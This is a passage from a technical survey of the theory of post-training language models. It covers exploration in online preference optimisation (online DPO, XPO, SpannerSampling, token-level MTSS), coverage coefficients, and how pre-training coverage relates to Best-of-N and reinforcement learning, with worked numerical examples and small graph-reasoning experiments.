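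Online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, has both scored, refits the policy to all the reward differences so far, and repeats. Its exploration is passive, because it finds a good response only if the current policy happens to generate one. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that, in the worst case, this method needs at least on the order of min(C, exp(R/β)) scores, even when d is a small constant. This can happen with only two possible responses. If the reference policy almost never generates the better one, the learner keeps scoring the worse one and learns nothing.

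The same paper introduces XPO, a one-line change to online DPO that adds an exploration bonus to the training loss. With linear softmax policies, XPO needs about d²/ε² scores, no matter how poorly the reference policy covers the optimum. But the bonus makes the loss non-convex, and nobody has found a way to minimise it in polynomial time.

SpannerSampling, Foster and colleagues' algorithm, works in two phases. In the first, it draws pairs of responses from the reference policy and subtracts one feature list from the other to get a difference v. It measures how unfamiliar v is by computing v′Σ⁻¹v, where the matrix Σ summarises the differences already stored. This value is small if the stored pairs already vary in the direction of v. If it exceeds a threshold, the algorithm has both responses scored, stores the pair and goes on to the next prompt. Otherwise it discards the pair without a score.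 In d dimensions, only a limited number of differences can be unfamiliar, so the number of scores stays polynomial in d however many pairs the algorithm draws. Drawing more pairs makes the algorithm more likely to find the rare kinds of response that the optimum favours.

In the second phase, the algorithm fits θ to the reward differences by least squares and explores with a modified softmax policy, which treats the predicted reward difference as zero wherever the features are still unfamiliar. Without this truncation, a wrong θ could predict a large reward in an untested direction and produce a policy with a density ratio far above C. The algorithm samples from the truncated policy by rejection sampling. It draws a response from the reference policy, keeps it with probability proportional to exp(predicted reward/β), and otherwise tries again. This takes about C draws per kept response. The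 new scores then improve the next fit.

| Method | Scores | Sampling calls |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | at least on the order of C in the worst case | equal to the number of scores |
| XPO | about d²/ε² | no polynomial bound known |
| SpannerSampling | about R²d² / (β · min(ε, β)) | about C · (R²/β²) · (number of scores)² |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so its formulas give only rough numbers. With R = 1, d = 10 and ε = β = 0.1, SpannerSampling needs about 10,000 scores and online DPO needs about 22,000 in the worst case, which is hardly a difference. With β = 0.05 and ε still at 0.1, the figures are 40,000 and nearly 500 million. The advantage in scores therefore depends on a weak penalty. The amount of sampling is much less attractive, at about 2 × 10^14 calls for β = 0.1 and C = 22,000. The trained policy is also a rejection sampler, so every response it generates after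 training again takes about C draws from the reference policy.

### Why the sampling cost stays

Foster and colleagues prove that the dependence on C is unavoidable in their framework, even with the strong oracle. For R = 1 and problems with a coefficient of at most C, any algorithm must either request a number of scores equal to at least an eighth of the number of possible responses, or make a number of sampling calls on the order of

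min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }.

The hard problem has a single prompt and one hidden response with a high reward. A policy from the class is unlikely to produce this response unless its weights point almost exactly in the right direction. When the weights have many dimensions, finding that direction by trial and error takes exponentially many attempts. The alternative is to sample from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about C samples.

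The middle term is the square root of the cap exp(1/β), so the bound is weaker than it looks when C is close to the cap. At β = 0.1, it guarantees only about 150 calls, up to a constant. The theorem also covers only learners that find responses by sampling. Some work on bandits with many actions assumes a routine that returns the response with the highest predicted reward, which Foster and colleagues note is not equivalent to sampling access in general.

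In the full-string version of the hidden-string example, SpannerSampling can need far more draws than scores. Take H = 100 and β = 0.014, at which the optimum writes the correct string about half the time. Suppose each response has a single feature, which is 1 for the correct string and 0 for every other. Two wrong strings have the same feature, so SpannerSampling discards the pair without requesting a score. The algorithm needs only a handful of scores, but it has to draw about 2^100 strings to find the correct one.

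SpannerSampling needs only a polynomial number of scores and runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and exp(1/β). Foster and colleagues show that no *proper* method can do both, under a standard conjecture about the hardness of logical satisfiability (the randomised exponential time hypothesis). Proper methods, such as online DPO and XPO, request scores only for fresh draws from policies in the class. A better training loss therefore could not let a proper method match SpannerSampling without rejection sampling.

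The proof uses a list of clauses, each requiring particular values for some of d binary variables. Finding values that satisfy many clauses at once is computationally hard, even approximately. Each clause becomes a response, and the weights θ encode an assignment of values. One extra response carries no information about the reward, and a policy in the class produces it nearly all the time unless its weights encode an assignment that satisfies many clauses. A proper method therefore either solves the hard problem or wastes its scores on the uninformative response. SpannerSampling draws that response just as often but doesn't have it scored.

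The restriction to proper methods excludes a lot in practice. For example, a training loop is improper if it draws many responses from the current model and sends only the most unusual ones for scoring. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) tests a similar novelty measure on real language models, using the model's own hidden states as features. It reports significant performance gains when the measure is used to select among responses at test time and when it is added to reinforcement learning. These results support the novelty measure, but not the assumption that rewards are linear in the features.

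### Exploring one token at a time

The lower bound treats a response as a single action. A language model can also continue from any prefix, and Foster and colleagues use this in a multi-turn version of their algorithm, MTSS. It needs a different policy class, with separate weights θₜ for each position t:

π_θ(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(⟨θₜ, φₜ(s, a)⟩ / β),

where s is the prefix and a the next token. MTSS also keeps a *core set* for each position, a small collection of prefixes with a next token whose features were unfamiliar when the algorithm found them. One round has the following steps.

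1. Start at the last position. For each prefix and token in its core set, reset to that prefix and write two kinds of continuation, one beginning with the stored token and one with a fixed comparison token, called the anchor. The current policies for later positions complete both.
2. Compute the reward of each continuation minus the KL penalty for its later tokens. The difference between the two results estimates how much better the stored token is than the anchor.
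3. Fit θₜ to these differences by least squares. The policy for this position is the reference policy reweighted by the fitted values, again with truncation and rejection sampling, but now over single tokens.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for the position before, and continue back to the first token.
5. Reset to the prefixes in the core sets and write forward with the new policies. At each later position, also draw some tokens from the reference policy. Add the prefix and token with the most unfamiliar features to that position's core set.

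After about dH² rounds (up to logarithmic factors), there must have been at least one in which step 5 found nothing unfamiliar at any position. MTSS returns the policy from such a round.

Working backwards is risky because the estimates for early tokens depend on the policies for later ones. Without a KL penalty, a small error can change which action looks best, and these errors can compound exponentially over the steps. With the penalty, the policy changes smoothly with the value estimates. If the estimates at a position are off by e, the objective falls by at most about e²/β, so an error of 0.01 at β = 0.1 lowers it by at most about 0.001. Foster and colleagues show that later errors have only a higher-order effect like this on earlier fits if the target accuracy ε is at most β²/4.

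Their theorem states that if the KL-regularised optimum belongs to the token-by-token class, the number of scores MTSS needs is polynomial in d, H, 1/β, 1/ε and a bound on the size of the weights. The number of sampling calls is polynomial in these quantities and in the *token-level* coverage coefficient, which replaces the sequence-level one. Foster and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with their example in which the token-level coefficient is 2 and the sequence-level coefficient is 2^H.

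For R = 1 and H = 100, C can be near 2^H only if β is at most about 0.014, as in the full-string problem. The condition on ε then requires an accuracy of about 0.00005. A polynomial in 1/ε and 1/β is still far better than 2^100, but Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and expect that more work could improve the exponents.

A step can be a single token or something longer, such as a lemma in a proof. With a uniform reference policy, the token-level coefficient is at most the vocabulary size, which may be tolerable. There are vastly more possible lemmas than tokens, so when each step is a lemma, the guarantee is useful only if the reference policy gives good lemmas a reasonable probability.

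### What the token-level theorem assumes

The assumption that the optimum is linear at every token is a strong one. By the formula for token-level ratios in the first section, the optimum multiplies the reference probability of token a after prefix s by M(s followed by a)/M(s), where M is the average of exp(r/β) over all completions. So β · log M(s followed by a) has to be linear in the features, up to a term that is the same for every token at that prefix. This quantity depends on everything that may follow the token, so it need not be linear even if the reward is linear in the features.

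Foster and colleagues give an example with two tokens, 1 and 2, responses of length two, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. Every response receives a reward b for its first token, and only the response 21 receives another b for its second. With b = log 30, or about 3.4, the optimal policy produces 21 with probability 0.91. The rewards are linear, but the features of the first token are the same for both choices, so every policy in the token-by-token class, whatever its weights, begins with 2 exactly half the time and produces 21 with probability at most 0.5. SpannerSampling still works on such problems, with features for the whole response, but the amount of sampling it needs again depends on C.

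Resets are easy to provide for plain text, since the developer only has to feed the prefix back into the model. In more general problems, access to resets can determine whether learning is tractable. Foster and colleagues cite earlier results for problems without a KL penalty, where the optimal values are linear and the best action beats the rest by a fixed gap. Such problems can be intractable for a learner that always starts from the beginning, but are tractable for one that can return to states it has visited. In MTSS, β plays the role of the gap.

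The full-string problem shows that resets alone are not enough. A learner that returns to the first 50 correct tokens of a 100-token string still scores 0 unless it guesses the other 50 exactly, and it gets the same 0 after a wrong prefix. It could already submit any string without resets, so it still needs about 2^99 scores on average.

This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem's bound is polynomial in the feature dimension d, which must be at least exponential in H if the designer has to fix the features before knowing the string. At the last position, the optimum prefers one token after the correct prefix and has no preference after any other prefix. To express this for every possible string, the features need at least 2^(H−1) dimensions, one for each prefix that might be correct.

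The same problem becomes easy with the right features. Suppose each position has a single feature, equal to 1 if all tokens so far are correct and 0 otherwise. M has the same value for all correct prefixes of a given length and is 1 for all wrong ones, so the optimum is linear with d = 1. The feature also shows after each token whether the string is still correct, like the feedback in the previous section's online variant, so a learner with resets needs about two draws per token, or 200 in total instead of 2^100. But this feature provides the same information as a person marking every step right or wrong. The theorem helps with long reasoning to the extent that a network has a small number of features that already indicate which partial solutions are promising.

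### Where sharper analyses put the coverage coefficient

Other researchers treat the whole response as one action and study the KL-regularised objective as a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the learner sees a prompt, picks one action and receives one score. They mostly count only scores and ignore the computation that sampling takes. Several use the fact that a policy computed from estimated rewards loses at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the estimates. Because the error is squared, the number of scores can grow like 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². But the mean is taken over responses from a policy near the optimum, while the scores come from other policies, so some measure of coverage is needed to relate the two.

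*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a coefficient D² that compares reward functions instead of policies. For any two candidate functions, the squared difference at any response is at most D² times their mean squared difference under the reference policy. The algorithm first collects scores for about D²/β² responses from the reference policy, enough to estimate every reward to within β. The policy computed from these estimates has a density ratio of at most e⁴, about 55, to the policies that matter in the final bound. A second stage draws about 1/(βε) responses from this better policy. Both counts also depend on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions.

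The bound therefore adds a coverage term to the accuracy term instead of multiplying the two. When Zhao and colleagues measure coverage by density ratios, however, their bound is the product of the coverage coefficient and 1/(βε), and they leave open whether an additive bound is possible in that case.

For the hidden string with partial credit, two candidate strings that differ in k positions give rewards that differ by at most k/H, with a mean squared difference of k/H². The square of the maximum difference is k times the mean squared difference, and k is at most H, so by definition D² = H, or 100 for a string of 100 tokens. In the full-string version, two candidates disagree on only two of the 2^H strings, which gives D² = 2^(H−1), the same order as blind search. D² reflects how much can be inferred about other responses from one score, which density ratios leave out.

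Either kind of coefficient can be the smaller one. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), which uses a penalty with the two policies swapped, gives an example of each case. In one, with three actions, the density ratio can be arbitrarily large while D² stays constant. In the other, D² exceeds the density ratio by a factor on the order of the number of features.

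#### Exploration from the penalty alone

The KL-regularised optimum for any candidate reward has a bounded density ratio to the reference policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses this to show that a learner can do without exploration bonuses. It simply computes the optimal policy for its current estimates and draws from it, and its total loss over T prompts grows only like log T. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove another term from this bound, the *eluder dimension*, which roughly counts how often a new response can surprise a learner that has fitted all earlier scores. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the total loss is of order

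(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(KT/δ),

where K is the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed probability of failure.

The factor exp(2/β) is a worst-case bound on the density ratio between any two policies the learner might use, so the formula still accounts for coverage through this factor. The factor doesn't depend explicitly on length, but it is about 5 × 10^8 at β = 0.1 and about 2^200 at β = 0.014, the value needed for the full-string problem with H = 100.

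If a learner adds a bonus for uncertain responses, its bound contains the eluder dimension instead of this factor. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proved such a bound, and a version for problems with several steps that has an additional dependence on H. Foster and colleagues point out that the algorithm is not computationally efficient in their framework. The eluder dimension is close to the number of features for linear rewards, but it is about 2^H for the full-string problem, because almost every new string can still have an unexpected reward.

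Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small simulation with three prompts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. The greedy learner lost less under strong and moderate penalties, but the learner with bonuses did better when the penalty was very weak. Their bounds predict this order, though results on such a small problem are weak evidence of how the approaches would compare on text.

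If the responses have no structure, the total loss depends directly on how many there are. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that with A separate actions and a sufficiently strong penalty, the total loss grows at least like (A/β) · log T in the worst case, and that a learner with bonuses comes within a logarithmic factor of this. Under a weak penalty, the loss grows like √(AT), as in ordinary bandit problems. For arbitrary strings of H binary tokens, A is 2^H.

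#### Paying for coverage once

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study online DPO after it has started to find good responses. They measure coverage by how much the features vary under each policy, which gives a coefficient no larger than the density ratio and sometimes much smaller. If each batch of comparisons is larger than a threshold proportional to this coefficient, every update brings the policy closer to the optimum, where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative. The learner then needs a total number of comparisons of about the coefficient times log(1/ε), where ε is the error in the weights. A learner that only compares responses from the initial policy needs about the coefficient times 1/ε².

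This helps to explain why online DPO often works better than offline DPO, but the first batch must still be as large as the coefficient. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier lower bounds, including that of Foster and colleagues, imply that any learner needs about this many samples. That holds for sampling calls, but XPO and SpannerSampling can work with far fewer scores.

Kim and colleagues also propose a method that needs only two rounds, and the amount of data it needs does not depend on coverage. Before training, it uses the responses' features to choose the most informative pairs, which it includes in the comparisons. This requires the features of responses that the reference policy may almost never generate. A learner in the framework of Foster and colleagues could obtain those features only by sampling the responses.

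## Pre-training: why the error grows with length but coverage need not

The number of samples that the online learners in the previous section need depends on how often the reference policy produces a good response. That policy comes from *pre-training*, which raises the probability that the network gives to each next token of existing text. Up to a constant, the average training loss for a whole sequence is the KL divergence between the data and the model, which tends to grow with the response length H. Chen and colleagues prove in *The Coverage Principle* that the model's usefulness for post-training need not decline at the same rate, so long responses can remain feasible. Post-training depends on the tail of the density ratio, and next-token prediction can control the tail much better than the mean.

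### What Best-of-N needs from the model

Let π_D be the distribution of the training data and π₀ the pre-trained model. For a response y drawn from π_D, the coverage profile from the first section is

Cov_N = the probability that π_D(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≥ N.

A low value means good coverage. If Cov_100 is 0.02, 2 per cent of the responses in the data are at least 100 times rarer under the model than in the data.

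The number N corresponds to a sampling budget. In *Best-of-N*, a developer draws N responses from the model, scores them all and keeps the best. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy π_T does well on the task. Cov_M(π_T) is the same probability with π_T in place of π_D. Chen and colleagues show that if Cov_M(π_T) is at most 1/2, then 2M · log(1/ε) draws bring the average reward of Best-of-N to within Cov_M(π_T) + ε of the average reward of π_T. For M = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 92 draws.

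Rejection sampling explains this number. Suppose we draw responses to a single prompt from π₀ and accept each with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M, capped at 1. An accepted response follows π_T except for the part that π₀ fails to cover. Each draw is accepted with probability at least 1/(2M), so 2M · log(1/ε) draws are all rejected with probability at most ε. Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring draw, which is at least as good as the accepted one.

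Conversely, for some rewards, Best-of-N falls short of π_T by at least half of Cov_2N(π_T). Let the reward be 1 for responses whose ratio is at least 2N, and 0 for all others. The expected reward of π_T is then Cov_2N(π_T). A single draw from π₀ has at most 1/(2N) of that expected reward, so the probability that N draws include a rewarded response is at most half of Cov_2N(π_T). Best-of-N may do better with other rewards, for instance those that are 1 for many different responses.

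Pre-training takes place before anyone has chosen a task, so the theory has to connect π_T to the data. If a response in the data is correct with probability 1/10 for every prompt, π_T can be the data distribution restricted to correct responses. By the 1/p cap from the first section, the density ratio of π_T to the data distribution is then at most 10, so Cov_N(π_T) is at most 10 times Cov_{N/10} for the data distribution. For a general success rate p, both factors of 10 become 1/p. Good coverage of the data therefore carries over to tasks where responses in the data are already correct fairly often. The bound is not useful for the full-string problem with uniformly random data, where 1/p is 2^H.

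### Predicting the number of draws from the loss

A first attempt to bound Cov_N starts from the KL divergence. Let w be the ratio π_D(y | x)/π₀(y | x), and consider the quantity log w − 1 + 1/w, which is never negative. Under π_D, the average of log w is the KL divergence, and the average of 1/w is at most 1 because it is a sum of probabilities under π₀. The average of the whole quantity is therefore at most the KL divergence. Since the quantity increases with w once w exceeds 1, Markov's inequality gives

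Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N) ≤ KL / log(N/e), for N > e.

The right-hand side equals ε when N = e · exp(KL/ε). For data that succeed at the task with constant probability, the predicted number of draws needed therefore grows like exp(KL/ε).

At a KL divergence of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 400 draws. But if the model differs from the data by a KL divergence of only 0.001 per token, the total over 10,000 tokens is 10, and the formula gives about 7 × 10^43 draws. The inequality is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, so no general conversion from KL to coverage could fix this prediction.

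Nor can a better learning method keep the KL divergence from growing with length. Chen and colleagues prove this with a model that has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1. There are two prompts. After the common one, every token is a fair coin flip whatever θ is. After the rare one, which has probability 1/(2n), the tokens are coin flips whose bias depends on θ. With probability at least 1/2, a training set of n examples never contains the rare prompt, so the learner knows nothing about θ. If it guesses wrong, it makes the same error at each of the H tokens, and these errors add up. Chen and colleagues state the result as a KL divergence of at least H/(4n), with probability at least 1/4, for any method that returns a model from this class. (In natural logarithms, their example gives a constant closer to 1/6 than to 1/4, with the same growth in H.)

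With n = 1,000 and H = 10,000, H/(4n) is 2.5, and at ε = 0.05 the formula gives about 10^22 draws. But the model is exactly right after the common prompt, which makes up 99.95 per cent of all prompts, so a single draw from the model there is as good as a draw from the data. Only the rare prompt can contribute to Cov_N, which is therefore at most 0.0005 for every N above 1.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) shows that this growth is a general feature of sequence-level KL. The paper splits the error into an approximation part, which arises when no model in the class matches the data, and an estimation part, which shrinks with more data. The approximation part is at most a constant times the smallest KL divergence in the class, at any length. The estimation part must grow at least linearly with H in the worst case, even if the model uses the same component to predict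 every position. How the error scales with length depends partly on the measure, however. For such models, the paper reports that under squared Hellinger distance the estimation part doesn't depend on H, but the approximation part can grow by a factor of H for computationally efficient methods.

### Infinite KL divergence with good coverage

An even simpler example has no prompts and only two responses, 0 and 1. Each training example is 1 with a small probability p, and maximum likelihood sets the model's probability of 1 to the share of 1s among the n training examples. For p = 0.001 and n = 500, the training set contains no 1s with probability 0.61. The model then assigns response 1 a probability of zero, so the density ratio for response 1 and the KL divergence are infinite.

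The coverage profile stays small because the only response the model fails to cover makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, so Cov_N is 0.001 for every N. If a response has probability p and the training set has many more than 1/p examples, the response's observed share is very likely at least p/2, so the density ratio is at most about 2. Chen and colleagues combine the two cases into a bound on Cov_N of order log(1/δ)/n, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every N ≥ 2.

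KL divergence multiplies the probability of a missing response by the logarithm of its density ratio, which may be infinite or proportional to H. The coverage profile includes only the probability. The coverage profile therefore suits a developer who can accept failure on a small share of prompts, but it doesn't help if the only useful response is missing.

### The main theorem

Chen and colleagues extend this from two responses to general model classes. They assume that the class contains π_D (*realizability*) and that the learner picks the model with the highest likelihood on n examples. To measure the size of an infinite class, let K(α) be the smallest number of representative models such that every model in the class has a representative whose log-probability for any full response is within α of its own. A smaller α requires more representatives.

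For N ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem bounds Cov_N by a constant times

F / log N + [ log K(c · log N) + log(1/δ) ] / n,

where c is a small constant and F is the minimum over α of log K(α)/n + α.

F / log N is the *fine* term. F counts models at high resolution, as standard results on estimating distributions do. Dividing by log N means that coverage improves as the sampling budget grows. The rest is the *coarse* term, which accounts for responses missing from the training data, as in the two-response example. Here, two models count as the same if their log-probabilities differ by less than c · log N, so this term often involves far fewer representatives than the fine term.

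Older theory gives weaker bounds. In the table, W is the largest density ratio between the data distribution and any model in the class. Log W can be proportional to H.

| Method of proof | Bound on Cov_N, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Bound the KL divergence, then convert | F · log W / log N |
| Bound the Hellinger distance, then convert | F |
| Bound coverage directly | F / log N + coarse term |

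The KL bound grows with length through log W, and the Hellinger bound does not improve as N grows. The direct bound needs both its fine and coarse terms, because for each one Chen and colleagues give examples in which maximum likelihood does as badly as that term allows.

#### Why the argument is one-sided

The proof compares the likelihood of a candidate model π with that of π_D on the same training examples. If π covers the data poorly, with Cov_N = 0.1, then roughly 10 per cent of the training examples should have a ratio of about N or more. The proof only requires the share to be at least half that, minus the coarse term. Low resolution is enough because the proof only has to estimate how many examples are uncovered, not how badly π does on each.

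Every uncovered example lowers the log-likelihood of π relative to π_D by at least about log N. With n examples, π therefore loses at least about 0.05 · n · log N. π can be selected only if it makes up for this loss by giving the other examples higher probabilities than π_D does.

A model π can gain only a limited amount of likelihood over π_D by chance. For data drawn from π_D, the expected value of π(y | x)/π_D(y | x) is at most 1, and so is that of the product of these ratios over the training set. By Markov's inequality, the likelihood of π exceeds that of π_D by a factor of e^t with probability at most e^−t. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gain in log-likelihood among K models is at most log(K/δ). The full proof caps the losses and then applies a similar bound to the gains alone, which produces F.

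Since the class contains π_D, the selected model's likelihood must be at least that of π_D. Its losses from uncovered examples therefore cannot exceed its possible gains, so Cov_N · log N is at most of order F, apart from the coarse term. This argument needs only a lower limit on the loss from an uncovered example. A bound on KL divergence would need an upper limit, because one response with an extreme ratio can dominate the mean, and that limit can be proportional to H for long responses.

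### How much length still matters

The size of the class can still depend on H. Chen and colleagues work this out for *autoregressive linear models*, in which the probability of the next token is proportional to exp(⟨θ, φ⟩). Here φ is a fixed list of d features of the prefix and the token, and the same weights θ apply at every position. The weights have length at most 1 and the features length at most B. For this class, log K(α) is about d · log(BH/α), and the bound on Cov_N becomes, up to constants,

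( d · [ log(BH / log N) + log(BHn) / log N ] + log(1/δ) ) / n,

where the first logarithm counts as zero if it is negative. H appears only inside logarithms. For B = 1, N = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the expression in square brackets is about 5 at H = 100 and about 10 at H = 10,000. Responses that are a hundred times longer thus double the bound, whereas the KL divergence can grow a hundredfold.

Large networks have too many parameters for a bound proportional to d to be useful. For models with arbitrarily many features, Chen and colleagues replace d and H by the *inherent variance*

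σ² = the average over responses from π_D of ∑ₜ ‖φₜ − (average of φₜ given the prefix)‖²,

where φₜ contains the features of token t together with its prefix. A token that the prefix determines completely adds zero, because its features equal their average. For a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the token adds 1. A response of 1,000 tokens with 20 such choices and otherwise predictable text has an inherent variance of 20. If every token is an even choice, as in uniformly random strings, it is 1,000. The inherent variance therefore works as an effective length that counts the uncertain tokens, weighted by how much their features vary. Chen and colleagues expect it to be well below its maximum of B²H in language, since most tokens are nearly certain given their prefix.

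For these models, the average Cov_N under maximum likelihood is at most of order

σ / √(n · log N) + B²/n.

If we ignore constants and the second term, reaching Cov_1,000 = 0.01 takes about 1,450 · σ² examples. That is 29,000 for the response with 20 choices and 1.45 million for the one with 1,000. The dependence on uncertain tokens cannot be removed in general, since Chen and colleagues show that when σ² is proportional to H, at least on the order of H examples can be necessary. A long proof with a decision in every line may therefore have a large effective length, even if most of its tokens are routine.

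### The graph-reasoning experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on small GPT-2-style transformers with 6 layers, 4 attention heads and 384 hidden dimensions. The prompt lists the edges of a graph and names a start and a target node. The response is a path between them, with one token per node. The graph's nodes are arranged in layers, edges run only from one layer to the next, and some nodes are dead ends. Because the graphs are artificial, the data distribution is known exactly, so the density ratios can be computed.

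#### Longer paths

One experiment used graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers of four nodes between start and target. In 94 per cent of the graphs, only one path reaches the target. In 5 per cent, half of the layers offer two usable nodes, and a parity rule determines which one appears in the data. The rule depends on every usable node in the graph, and the model cannot learn it from the available examples. In the remaining 1 per cent, four layers offer a choice, and the choice in the data is random. The models trained for 40,000 steps on 512,000 examples, and the results are medians over 16 runs.

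At the end of training, the KL divergence grew linearly with the number of layers, while Chen and colleagues found no dependence on length in Cov_16. This can happen if the model avoids dead ends but guesses evenly wherever the parity rule applies. Its density ratio on the data's path is then 2 to the power of half the number of layers, which is 16, 256 and 4,096 for 8, 16 and 24 layers. All three ratios reach the threshold of 16, so the hard graphs add 0.05 to Cov_16 at every length. Their contribution to the KL divergence is proportional to the number of guesses, so it triples from 8 to 24 layers.

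The experiment shows that the two measures can diverge, but Chen and colleagues designed it to show this and kept the share of hard graphs at 5 per cent. If longer problems more often contained a step that the model cannot learn, coverage would get worse with length too. The responses also have at most 26 tokens, far fewer than the thousands in a reasoning trace.

#### Which measure predicts success

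The other experiment tested which checkpoint, or saved intermediate version of a model, is best for repeated sampling. The graphs had eight intermediate layers, two of which offered a choice between an odd and an even node. Chen and colleagues first trained a model for 200,000 steps on three kinds of graph in equal shares, and then for 50,000 steps on two of them. In the second stage, 90 per cent of the examples used nodes whose parity matched that of the layer, and 10 per cent used nodes of the opposite parity. The prompt is in principle enough to determine which rule applies, but the model couldn't learn to do this during the second stage.

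A model in this position has to split its probability between two paths. The table compares an even split with one that copies the 90/10 frequencies, assuming the model has otherwise learned the task perfectly. *Pass@N* is the probability that at least one of N draws is correct.

| | Even division | 90/10 division |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov_4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
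| Pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The 90/10 model has the lower loss and is better for a single draw, but the even model is better for eight draws. Similarly, during training in the experiment, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage was best partway through and then worsened as the model neglected the rarer rule. Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints by Pass@4, Pass@8 and Pass@12. The KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted success about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large N.

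Developers normally cannot compute the coverage profile because they don't know π_D, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. The tournament compares each checkpoint with every other, counting the held-out examples to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. It selects the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. In the graph experiment, checkpoints selected this way were better for repeated sampling than those selected by KL divergence.

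### From maximum likelihood to gradient steps

The main theorem assumes that the learner finds the model with the highest likelihood. In practice, training takes many small gradient steps. Chen and colleagues analyse stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for autoregressive linear models, with one step per response and each response used once. After T steps, the average of Cov_N over the models along the way is at most of order

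(1 / log N) · ( σ/√T + B²H/T ).

The second term depends on the length H again, and a better analysis can't remove this dependence. For any constant step size, there is a problem instance whose inherent variance is at most 1 and for which Cov_N stays at or above a constant times H/(T · log N), capped at a constant, throughout training.

This happens because prompts differ in how strongly they affect the weights. The gradient for a response is a sum over its H tokens. For some prompts this sum grows in proportion to H, so the step size must be of order 1/(BH) or less to keep training stable. For other prompts the gradient stays small, and the model needs on the order of H steps to learn them at that step size.

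*Gradient normalisation* solves this by dividing the average gradient of a batch by its own length plus a small constant, so that no batch can move the weights too far. With K responses per batch, the bound becomes

σ / √(T · log N) + B²/T + B / (K · log N),

which has no explicit dependence on H. The batches are necessary because normalising the gradient of a single response would bias the direction of the average step, but batches without normalisation would not be enough. The price is a larger number of examples: for a target of Cov_N = ε, the leading term grows like 1/ε³ instead of the 1/ε² of maximum likelihood.

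Developers of language models mostly use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. Chen and colleagues think Adam may have a similar advantage over SGD but have not proved it. They do prove that SGD can avoid the dependence on H in another way, by taking a gradient step after every token, both in training and while the model writes a response. The weights return to their earlier values after each response.

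### What the assumptions leave out

Realizability is a strong assumption for text, since no network matches the distribution of human writing exactly. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample with two models. The first is slightly wrong on common prompts but never far from the data. The second is perfect on common prompts but makes one response on a rare prompt far too unlikely. The first has better coverage, but maximum likelihood can select the second because many small losses add up to more than a few large ones. The tournament does not need realizability, and under certain convexity conditions maximum likelihood also tolerates a mismatch much better.

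The results for linear models, including those on SGD, assume frozen features, while a real network learns its features during pre-training. The main theorem covers networks in principle, but K(α) may be so large for them that the bound is too loose to be informative. The theory also assumes that pre-training and post-training use the same distribution of prompts, and it considers coverage of whole responses. Coverage of the answer alone may be much better, because many reasoning traces can lead to the same answer.

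### Training for coverage, and keeping it

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, changed the procedure for supervised fine-tuning, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which the model imitates example responses. Their method records the initial loss on each example and leaves out of each batch the examples whose loss has since fallen the most. This stops the model from raising the probability of responses it could already produce with a few draws.

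On a graph task with eight valid paths per prompt, standard fine-tuning had the lowest loss and the best Pass@1, but three variants of filtering had much better Pass@8. Malladi and colleagues then applied TailSFT to OLMo-3 7B, an open language model. On the programming benchmark MBPP+, Pass@16 rose from 74.7 to 78.8 per cent while Pass@1 fell from 53.0 to 51.4. Pass@16 also rose from 15.2 to 18.3 per cent on AIME mathematics competition problems, but it did not improve on another mathematics benchmark, OMEGA-500. After reinforcement learning from the resulting checkpoints, Pass@1 was up to 3.9 percentage points higher than with standard fine-tuning. These results extend the argument to a model of practical size, though Malladi and colleagues measured coverage with Pass@16, not density ratios.

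Evidence from reinforcement learning with rare rewards supports the same conclusion. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models failed completely to learn a behaviour when they initially gave it almost no probability. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) examines how coverage changes during pre-training of robot policies and how this affects their later training.

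For Best-of-N, good coverage is enough, because all draws come from the same model. Reinforcement learning changes the model during training, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can destroy the coverage the model started with. In the paper's example, the base model finds the best response in at most six draws on average. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, then makes that response exponentially unlikely while the average reward keeps rising, and it can need exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the base model. The paper also shows that repeatedly resetting the reference policy to the latest model prevents the collapse, because a strong penalty can then keep each stage of training close to its starting point without stopping progress over many stages.

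## Policy gradient with a reward for the whole answer or for each token

In the example by Huang and colleagues, the base model could already find the best response within a few draws, but the training method then lost it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study a setting where the training method is close to the best possible, so the remaining difficulty comes from the base model. *Policy gradient* methods draw responses, have them scored and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The number of scores needed can grow exponentially with the response length H if each response gets a single score, but grows linearly if the learner gets an exact verdict after each token.

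### One correct response and a margin

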